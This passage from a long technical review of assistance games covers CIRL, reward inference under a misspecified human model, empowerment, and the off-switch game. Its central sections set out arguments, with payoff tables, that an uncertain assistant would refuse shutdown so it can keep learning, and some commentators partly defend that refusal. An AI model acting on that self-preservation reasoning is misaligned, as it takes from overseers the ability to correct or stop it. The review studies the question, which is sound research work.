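| Learned alongside the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The network in the last row nevertheless predicted behaviour well. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new grids, compared with 62.0% for the network that had learned from known rewards. This is the problem Christiano described, since the better predictor had learned an almost worthless reward function.

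Learning the planner also introduced error, because a neural network plans only approximately. An exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour earned 98.1% with the optimal demonstrator, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. The exact planner also did better with all five biased, noiseless demonstrators. But it earned only 8.7% with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators. In these simulations, misjudging noise often hurt performance much more than ignoring a bias did.

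*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that make choices in games. Fitting preferences and decision-making flaws together generally predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on the preferences the researchers had intended. But the results from the grids suggest that better predictions don't guarantee that the inferred preferences are right.

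People may also still be learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. In general, its behaviour reveals the best action in each situation but not how the other actions compare. If the learner is noisily rational, the paper derives a limit on the error in the inferred rewards, which depends on how often the learner visited each situation. But a perfectly noisily rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic.

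Some choices may not reflect a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that researchers often make people choose between options they can't compare. Someone who can't compare two job offers might pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that treated this as noise would conclude that the person considers the offers about equally good, though the person never made that judgment.

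### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a model that assumes people choose optimally tolerates no error. A noisily rational model tolerates some. If a person has some chance of taking any action but is most likely to take the best ones, an assistant with this model and unlimited data will learn a reward function with the right optimal policies, however the person's mistakes are distributed among the other actions.

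A mistake that someone makes most of the time breaks this condition. As Shah explained in an interview with Filan, a noisily rational model treats a systematic mistake as something the person wanted to do.

The guarantee also requires the assistant to know the person's discount factor and how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that small errors in these would still lead to similar policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor, the assistant can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the person's.

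Some rewards cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose entering an office is worth 900 and leaving it one step later costs 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cost counts as 900 on entry, so the visit is worth nothing and these rewards have no effect on behaviour. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.9 therefore can't tell whether they are part of what the person wants. If the true factor is 0.91, the same visit loses 10, which could outweigh everything the person really cares about.

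Most designers would rule out such a strange reward function. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these failures, but the designer would have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too find a worst case, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but the assistant's estimate of θ is badly wrong. They construct it by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the assistant observes, and they consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

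They then prove that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply the data distinguish one θ from another. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving D halves this limit. The main condition is that an option which becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises must not become more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues argue that this is natural for many choices, but they also give a simple navigation task where it fails.

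A further formula limits D when the assistant has the wrong discount factor. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the limit is about 11. But a model that assigned all five actions equal probability would never have a divergence above about 1.6, so the formula gives no useful guarantee in this case.

The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and collected demonstrations from ten real people playing a game called Lunar Lander. They trained a policy to imitate the ten players, then moved the assistant's model of human choice towards it in steps. The inferred reward improved as the model did, and small errors in the model were never disastrous. However, θ was a single number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad.

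Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function best fits the data, which is rarely true. They add that two reward functions can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Better models of people therefore seem likely to help when the designer already knows roughly what a person might want and has only a few numbers to estimate. The theorem and the experiments give little reason to expect the same for open-ended goals.

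### Can an assistant steer what it learns?

Armstrong also worries that an assistant might influence the evidence about what people want. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a person's home or office and considers both equally likely to be right. A correct delivery is worth 10 points, and the energy used in going to the office subtracts 3. If the robot asks, it scores 10 when the answer is "home" and 7 when it is "office", for an average of 8.5. But if its designers define the right destination as whatever the person says, the robot can pressure the person into saying "home" and score 10 every time.

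A robot that uses Bayes' rule in a CIRL game has no such incentive, because θ is fixed before the robot does anything. If it knows that a pressured person will say "home" regardless, it learns nothing from the answer. It would deliver to the home and be right half the time, earning 5 on average, so it does better by asking without pressure. If it wrongly believes that pressure doesn't affect the answer, it sees no benefit in applying any.

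Armstrong replies that a bad human model can lead to much the same behaviour. Suppose people refuse heroin when asked, but want more after being forced to take it. An assistant that assumes people always know and pursue what they want has to find a reward function that fits both facts. It might conclude that heroin is good for anyone who has been forced to take it, and so force it on people without asking. The assistant treats the effects of addiction as evidence of what the person wanted all along, even though it isn't trying to bias its own learning.

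CIRL can't easily avoid this by letting preferences change, because θ is fixed throughout the game. It therefore has no simple way to distinguish someone who learns to like strawberries from someone the assistant has turned into an addict.

### Better evidence about people

Besides demonstrations, an assistant can learn from people's explanations of what they want, their corrections, their answers to questions and their comments on each other's choices. It still needs a model of the human, but different kinds of evidence can expose different errors in it. For instance, a student's complaint about missing a deadline would count against the theory that they enjoy working all night.

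Researchers can also study people's mistakes when the researchers already know what those people want. In the interview with Shah, Filan mentions experiments that pay people in lottery tickets. To someone who wants the prize, two tickets are worth twice as much as one because they double the chance of winning. The researcher so knows the relative value of different payments and can look for errors in how people pursue them.

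Biases can even make people easier to understand if the assistant knows about them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person choosing whether to risk falling into a hole to reach a reward. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the assistant learns nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic person heads for the larger reward, so the assistant learns which reward is larger.

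Cognitive science might eventually supply better models of people. Christiano accepts that enough progress in the field could solve the problem, but he thinks such progress is much more likely to show that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined".

### Helping without inferring goals

Some researchers try to avoid the question by building assistants that increase people's empowerment, meaning their control over their surroundings. Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the state of the world some steps later. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach four rooms has an empowerment of two bits, and opening a door to four more raises it to three.

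*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, always succeeded. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when it considered every square a possible goal. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the goal-inferring assistant had two candidates that included the real goal.

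Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with an automatic copilot. The players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that was also rewarded for a rough measure of empowerment. But if this reward was too large, the copilot hovered instead of landing, since landing leaves the player with fewer options.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They trained it to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer probably had a real decision to make. In a user study, the 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

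An empowerment assistant doesn't need a model of how people choose, but it relies on assumptions about their goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that maximising a version of empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead and all goals are, roughly speaking, equally likely. Real goals are not equally likely, and a person who wants one particular thing may gain little from having more options. Giving one person more control can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes learned assistants that help their user but leave a bystander in the same position whatever the bystander does.

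## Does an assistant stop deferring once it has learned all it can?

An assistant that learns badly may serve the wrong goal, but learning well creates a different problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in the off-switch game, the assistant's incentive to wait for the human's decision shrinks to zero as its uncertainty about what the human wants does.

Suppose the assistant has a bell-shaped belief about its plan's value, with a mean of 10. As the belief narrows, the gain from consulting a rational human falls, and so does the rate of random errors at which consulting a fallible one is still worthwhile:

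| Standard deviation of the belief | Gain from waiting for a rational human | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.96 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

The human judges as well in the last row as in the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a capable assistant would stop deferring even sooner, while it was still very uncertain. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, sets out the argument.

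### The option of staying on to learn

Yudkowsky's assistant initially assigns a probability of one third to each of three candidates for the right utility function, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The assistant also believes that people's behaviour depends on which candidate is right. If it is U₂, they will pursue a goal of their own, V₂, whose results are fairly good under U₂, and likewise for U₁ and U₃.

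The assistant starts to act on U₁ and sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ equally likely. Carrying on with U₁ would now be foolish. Its other options might be worth:

| The assistant | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues U₂ | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| Pursues U₃ | −40 | 100 | 30 |
| Pursues a compromise | 40 | 40 | 40 |
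| Shuts down and lets the humans take over | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stays on, learns which is right, then pursues it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last option, the assistant should shut down if people would do better than its best compromise, even if it believes that they are less capable than it is and that their goals differ somewhat from its own. Yudkowsky notes that people wouldn't always do better. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples would probably score higher than anything people would do.

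Scott Alexander, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), points out that the case for shutting down looks stronger when there are more possible goals. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) An assistant that divides its resources between two incompatible goals achieves about half the maximum for whichever is right. With a thousand goals it achieves about a thousandth, so people would do better even if their goals matched the right one only loosely.

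However, the assistant can refuse to shut down, learn which utility function is right, and then pursue it. If the best outcome is worth 100 and learning reduces that by 5, this option is worth 95. It is better than shutting down unless learning reduces the value by more than 40.

Alexander illustrates the point with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its makers tell it to let them switch it off, because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The humans' advantage was knowing the colour, and the AI could learn that without shutting down.

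### Why it would resist before learning anything

The assistant resists being switched off even while it is uncertain, because it is choosing between whole plans and can carry out the plan that includes learning only if it keeps running. It therefore compares 95 with 60 while it is still at 50–50. The household assistant that ignored a command to switch off so that it could offer to water the plants reasoned the same way.

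Yudkowsky argues more generally that if people can predict that the assistant will eventually want to run things without them, a sufficiently capable assistant can too, and will act now as though it had already learned everything. He thinks this would take no more than the reasoning of a very able human, and perhaps less.

The off-switch theorem doesn't rule out an assistant that stops deferring once it has learned all it can, because the game ends after the human's answer, so the assistant has no later round in which to use what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an assistant with perfect knowledge of what someone wants might still need an off switch, since the person might know a fact that makes its plan disastrous. But an assistant that can keep running to learn what people want can often learn such facts too.

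Its resistance depends on how far it trusts its own learning. If it expects to reach the wrong conclusion with probability f, staying on is worth

100 × (1 − f) − 40f − 5 = 95 − 140f,

so it should shut down if f is above one quarter. Neth gives two reasons for an AI to have some doubts of this kind: exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable, and any physical system can malfunction. But these doubts won't reliably make it defer. Neth's point is that an agent that doesn't fully trust its own updating may sometimes reject free information, and then it has less reason to consult the human too.

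Yudkowsky thinks self-doubt might keep an assistant deferring after it has learned all it can, though nobody knows how to build it in. When people try to switch it off, the assistant would have to conclude that its own reasoning will go wrong whatever evidence it considers. Normally it would treat the attempt as more evidence, update on it, and trust the result.

He compares the belief the assistant would need to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has announced that whichever city the traveller chooses will be the wrong one. The assistant would have to believe that every conclusion it could reach about its goal would be wrong in the same way, leaving shutdown as the only good choice. Arbital leaves open whether any decision theory can turn this into a working design.

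### Uncertainty that never goes away

If learning removes an assistant's reason to defer, Yudkowsky argues, a designer can't preserve that reason by making the assistant's uncertainty permanent. Letting the humans take over is worth 60 only because they would do one thing if U₂ were right and another if U₃ were. An assistant that believes this can learn which is right by watching them, so its uncertainty would not be permanent. If it instead believes they would do the same thing in either case, then they can only offer a compromise, and a more capable assistant will expect its own compromise to be at least as good. It would then compare its own 40 with 40 or less from the humans, and would have no reason to shut down.

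The assistant's uncertainty might also have nothing to do with human behaviour, so no observation could resolve it. It would then act on the probability-weighted average of the remaining utility functions, as the robot does on the last turn of the paperclip game. This average is a fixed utility function, and the assistant has the usual reasons to protect it.

A forum post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, therefore attributes an agent's caution to how much it expects its beliefs to change, rather than to how uncertain it is. The post adds that this expected information gain falls towards zero fairly quickly as the agent acts.

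On his podcast, AXRP (2021), Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether an assistant would eventually run out of things to learn from people. Hadfield-Menell answered that this need not happen if preferences drift. He also argued that people must make an effort to work out what they want, so even the ideal assistant would stop before learning everything.

Neither point restores the incentive to defer. Drift gives the assistant a reason to keep watching people, but it can watch them without letting them switch it off. And if it stops learning because further answers take too much effort to get, it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities. In the exchange that Alexander published, Yudkowsky argues to Russell that the assistant stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain.

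### What if the assistant is right?

Ivan Vendrov replied to Yudkowsky's argument in 2022 by asking whether shutting down would be a mistake. If people's true values are U₂ or U₃, the 95 is a real gain for them, and they would lose 35 by switching the assistant off. The refusal does harm in Yudkowsky's example because the three candidates don't include people's true values, presumably because the assistant's prior gave those values a probability of zero.

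Vendrov concludes that the objection combines two others. The first is that the assistant has the wrong prior, and the second is that competitive pressure may lead developers to select systems that get things done over systems with accurate beliefs. He doesn't claim that this makes the approach promising, since an assistant with a broad enough prior might be too difficult to build.

Hadfield-Menell had taken a similar view in the AXRP interview. He said designers wouldn't need an off switch if they had set up the inference correctly and the assistant had truly removed its uncertainty. But he also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become perfectly rational optimisers in the limit.

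An assistant can still learn people's true values if its prior gives them a tiny probability, but not if it gives them none. If the odds on those values start at one to a million, twenty independent observations that each favour them two to one raise the odds to about even, and thirty raise the odds to about a thousand to one. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a machine should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complex ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly.

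In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell also argued that the off-switch theorem covers the option of staying on. "Do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other, so the assistant should propose it and wait, unless it already knows what the human will decide. This argument holds if the human is rational and judges the plan by the same utility function as the assistant. Someone who stands to gain 95 will say yes, so the assistant loses nothing by asking. But the people in Yudkowsky's example pursue V₂ or V₃ and may refuse a plan that is excellent under U₂ or U₃, so an assistant that expects a refusal does better by not asking.

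Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much small errors matter. Russell said that if the assistant learned a utility function 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. However, he was measuring the error by its effect on the outcome, and a small error in the assistant's assumptions, such as a slightly wrong discount factor, can lead to a much larger error in what it learns. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule people can currently write down would settle on an average so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

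Alexander did not side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thinks the answer depends mainly on whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. He thinks Russell's replies make sense if it couldn't, and Yudkowsky's if it could.

### No way around value learning

Paul Christiano agrees that the difficulty lies in learning the right values, but doesn't think this makes the argument less important. The argument shows that uncertainty alone won't make an assistant corrigible once the assistant has taken all the evidence into account. Designers therefore still need a procedure that would learn the right values from unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to find, and had hoped corrigibility would make it unnecessary. They can't accept Vendrov's suggestion to treat the wrong prior as a separate problem, because they wanted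 the off switch to protect against a wrong prior.

Christiano allows that uncertainty could still be useful if the assistant is far from having learned all it can. He understood from a conversation with Russell that Russell believed cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that people would always have a good enough model of human values for the AI systems of the time. Christiano finds this plausible mainly for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. He also thinks an assistant might learn the narrower fact that people want to be able to correct it, in which case the problem of fully updated deference might not matter much.

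Vendrov replied that perhaps the two of them disagreed only about how to explain the problem. He would rather point people to Christiano's own work on inferring goals, which directly challenges the approach's premises, than tell them that the approach violates corrigibility.

### How long would it keep learning?

Rohin Shah is not worried by an assistant that refuses to be switched off, provided it has the right set of possible rewards and the right human model. In the same way, parents who wanted the best for their toddler wouldn't kill themselves because the toddler, in a fit of anger, wished they were dead. He also doesn't mind that the assistant ends up optimising a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect to get them wrong, but this assistant would first spend a very long time learning what the reward should be.

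Shah gives a rough calculation for a superintelligent assistant with billions of years ahead of it. The assistant should spend a thousand years learning one bit about the reward if that bit has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it does afterwards. Over one billion years, a thousand-year delay loses a millionth of the total value, and a one-in-a-million chance of doubling that value gains the same amount on average. Learning to avoid a catastrophe would be worth far more.

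This works only if the assistant is extremely patient. With a discount rate of 1% a year, it would value a reward a thousand years away at less than a twenty-thousandth of an immediate one, and would start acting much sooner. Studying for longer also doesn't help an assistant whose model of the human is wrong, because it would misread the additional evidence too.

Shah accepts that a slightly wrong model of humans might produce a slightly wrong reward function, and that this might be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. But he doubts that an assistant could easily conclude that people don't mind being murdered, because there is so much evidence that they do.

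A critic replied that people's everyday behaviour is weak evidence of how they would rank possible distant futures. People might want utopia even though hardly anyone spends the day writing a program to bring it about. Shah answered that any realistic assistant would also learn from what people say, and they can say that some futures would be terrible. But he agreed that losing the off switch leaves less room for error.

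### Should correction work when the values are wrong?

Both sides accept that an assistant that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring when it has nothing more to learn, and may resist correction earlier if it can foresee that point. They also accept that this is fine if the assistant has learned the right values. A comment under *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes such a system as "aligned but not corrigible". The two sides disagree about whether people should still be able to correct an assistant that has learned the wrong values and can't tell.

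The value of such a safeguard depends on how likely and how serious the error is. Suppose people would press the switch whether or not the assistant was right, and would achieve 60 by themselves. With probability p, the assistant's hypotheses leave out what they want, and its plan does them harm worth −1,000 instead of the 95 it expects. An assistant that always obeys the switch is then better for them if

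60 > 95 × (1 − p) − 1,000p,

which is true when p is above about 3.2%. If the harm were only −100, p would have to be above about 18%. The assistant can't make this calculation itself, because by its own lights p is zero.

This is the case for designs that make obedience independent of the assistant's estimate of what people want, such as Nayebi's ranked objectives. The design uses several objectives because of a proof that, in a broad class of problems where an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward, no single reward function can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority. The assistant compares its options by whether they comply, and considers their value for the task only to break ties. It would obey an instruction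 to shut down even if staying on were worth 95 million.

Some systems need to be more obedient than others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) specifies the circumstances in which agents must not try to prevent shutdown requests, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. Hadfield-Menell says in the AXRP interview that the right degree of obedience depends on how confident designers are that they have identified everything relevant to the decision. He thinks a self-driving car roughly meets this standard, so it can weigh a passenger's command against its own judgement. When designers are much less sure, he thinks the system should simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

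## Can an assistant of this kind be built?

Most of the arguments so far assume that an assistant can work out the best action given its beliefs. For nearly a decade, researchers could compute that action only in toy games with about ten possible goals. In 2025 an assistant learned to help people in a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and in 2026 several groups applied similar ideas to language models. None of these experiments included an off switch, so they test whether such assistants are useful but not whether they would defer.

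### The first algorithms

The coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined in 2016 could plan for both players, but only if the human always chose the best action. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced this ideal human with a model of teaching from cognitive science. Their human is noisily rational but judges each action by everything that follows from it, including what the robot will do once its belief has changed. The probability that a human with goal θ takes an action is proportional to

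exp(β · Q),

where Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action. Here a higher β means a more rational human, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch formula.

The robot uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to interpret the human's actions. Its interpretation therefore depends on Q, which itself depends on how the robot will interpret the action. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step of the game. At each step, they look for a way for the human to act and a way for the robot to interpret the action that are consistent with each other.

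A test of this approach used a simulated kitchen with three ingredients. In one example, the human wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. The human waits for a turn instead of adding an ingredient. The robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A robot that assumes the human is not teaching sees the same pause and still makes the wrong meal. With four recipes and a less noisy human (β = 5), the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human acted as if alone and the robot used ordinary IRL. With a very noisy human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

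The next obstacle was speed, because the number of rules the coordinator could give the human grows quickly as goals are added. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik and colleagues avoid searching through these rules. The human knows θ, so once the robot's plan is fixed, including its reply to each human action, the human's best action for each goal can be found by simply comparing the available actions. The planner therefore needs to search only the robot's actions. In the cooking game with sandwiches and soup, that means 4 options per step instead of 64, and the number stays at 4 however many recipes there are. The method also works for a noisily rational human.

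The standard method took 395 seconds to solve a game with two ingredients and three recipes, and the new method took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in about 0.3 seconds. An approximate version handled seven ingredients, and one of the games had about 10¹⁰ states. But the human still chose from only a handful of recipes, and real users have far more goals.

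### Building houses with an unknown blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. They work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. θ is the whole blueprint, so there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An action earns a point if it brings the structure one step closer to the blueprint and loses a point if it takes the structure one step further away. The assistant gets no instructions and has to learn from what the person builds and breaks.

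Training begins with a fixed model of how people build, which turns the game into a single-agent POMDP. The assistant then looks for its best response to that model. This loses part of what distinguished CIRL from the older hidden-goal problem of Fern and colleagues, because the simulated person no longer chooses a policy to help the assistant learn. The model can only reproduce teaching that occurred in the human data.

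Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a neural network by trial and error, failed even on this simpler problem. An untrained assistant usually places the wrong blocks and loses points, so the PPO assistants learned early in training to do almost nothing. The best of them made somewhat more progress, partly because it was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, since it might gain by preventing the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

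Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. An assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on the person and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero's network therefore takes the history of the game and produces four outputs:

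- The probability of choosing each possible assistant action.
- An estimate of the total reward still to come.
- The probability of each block type at each location in the blueprint.
- The probability of each action the person might take next.

The third output is the assistant's belief about θ. It needs only 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 locations, instead of one for each possible house. These can't represent a belief that the roof is either all wood or all stone. But the reward adds up location by location, so they are enough to calculate an action's expected immediate reward. If the network gives a stone block an 80% chance of being right, placing it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40%, placing it would lose 0.2 points on average, and the assistant would usually do better to help elsewhere until it had seen more.

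To choose an action, the program simulates many ways the game could continue. It picks a promising action, samples the person's reply from its predictions, works out the new state and adds the expected reward. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come. It prefers the actions it explored most often. Training then adjusts the network's outputs to better match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the person's actual actions and the true blueprint.

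Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that had not appeared in training:

| | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### Where the human model came from

The assistant also needed a simulated person who built like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two were trained with reinforcement learning solely to finish the house. They predicted real people's actions poorly and were much too efficient, completing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people.

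Three other models imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. The models predicted individual actions well but made small errors that accumulated. After ten minutes, the best model had completed 41% of the house, while real people had completed 80%.

The last three used the piKL method, which starts from an imitation model and searches for actions that earn reward while staying close to what a person would do. The version trained on all 18 sessions completed 75% of the house in ten minutes and predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation. When the researchers paired every assistant with every human model, the assistants trained with piKL models generally did best and those trained with the two efficient builders did worst. Assuming near-optimal behaviour therefore made the assistants worse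 here too, although 18 sessions of data were enough to improve on that assumption considerably.

### Tests against other methods and with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants using methods that resemble the early stages of language model training. The first learned from 10,000 simulated sessions, with the blueprint hidden, to predict what a person would build. The second started from this model and learned to imitate the experienced human assistant through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The first built 2.3% of the house and the second 2.9%, compared with 26.0% for AssistanceZero.

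The comparison favours AssistanceZero in one respect, because the SFT assistant had only nine sessions with a human assistant to imitate, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in simulation with a reward computed from the true blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test a full RLHF assistant. They explain that in RLHF people usually compare single responses, and it is hard to judge whether a builder should have stepped left or up.

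In the user study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

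Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others as well. The theory predicts this behaviour because a correction is evidence about θ, so breaking one block can give the assistant information about the whole wall.

But the conditions were unusually favorable. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about right. The reward had the correct form, and during training the computer could check the assistant's beliefs against the true blueprint. Nobody has a blueprint of what a person wants from life, or even from a long project at work. The study also gave people their goals instead of asking them to pursue their own. It shows that an assistant can act well under uncertainty about a vast number of goals, but it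 doesn't test what happens when the true goal is missing from the prior, as in Carey's examples, or when the assistant would rather keep working than stop.

### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero works in practice but has no proof that it finds a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the human sees a preference θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. Unlike the assistant in the original CIRL game, this one sees its reward after each round.

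The players have to learn a shared code as they go, which is the problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open in 2016. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure their success by *assistance regret*. Over T rounds, this is

α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward the players actually earned),

where the best pair is chosen with hindsight and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the best pair would have earned 900 and the players earned 600, the regret is 300 when α is 1.

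The algorithms guarantee low regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so in the long run the players earn on average at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. In the example, this fraction of 900 is about 569, so players with 600 would have beaten the standard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most complexity theorists believe to be different, are the same.

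The difficulty is the number of possible codes. With ten preferences and four actions for each player, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, pairs of policies. The algorithm relies on the fact that an assistant's policy works like a menu, pairing each human action with a response and letting the human choose the pair they like best. Adding an option helps less when the menu already has many good ones. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and when it holds, fast methods can find a choice at least 63% as good as the best one.

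How quickly the players reach this level depends on whether they can agree on anything beforehand. If they can't, the regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If they start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the human can communicate a new policy instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it by trial and error. The regret then grows roughly as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

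This scheme requires little of the assistant, which needs to know only its available actions and the rewards it has received, and can use any of several standard learning algorithms. The human's role is much harder to imagine in practice, because the human has to compute good joint policies for both players, change them rarely and carry out their own part exactly. The proof therefore shows that two programs could learn to cooperate efficiently, but leaves open whether a person and a program could. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave longer tasks with a fixed preference, such as building a house, to future work.

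### Correcting an assistant in one step

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also from July 2026, examines when the full game has an easy solution. In its block-building example, two blocks are already stacked and two remain. Suppose the wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

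Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. The human puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human isn't teaching reasons that someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had started with a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, with the same result. The human has no way to get the wide shape, however carefully they act. This happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is below one third.

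One round of reasoning about each other fixes this. The human considers how a slightly noisy version of this robot would respond, and finds it better to place a block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. A robot that expects the human to reason like this takes a block at the side as proof that they want the wide shape, even if it had thought this very unlikely. The human can then get either shape whatever the robot believed at the start, which is what the paper means by corrigible, a sense that doesn't involve an off switch.

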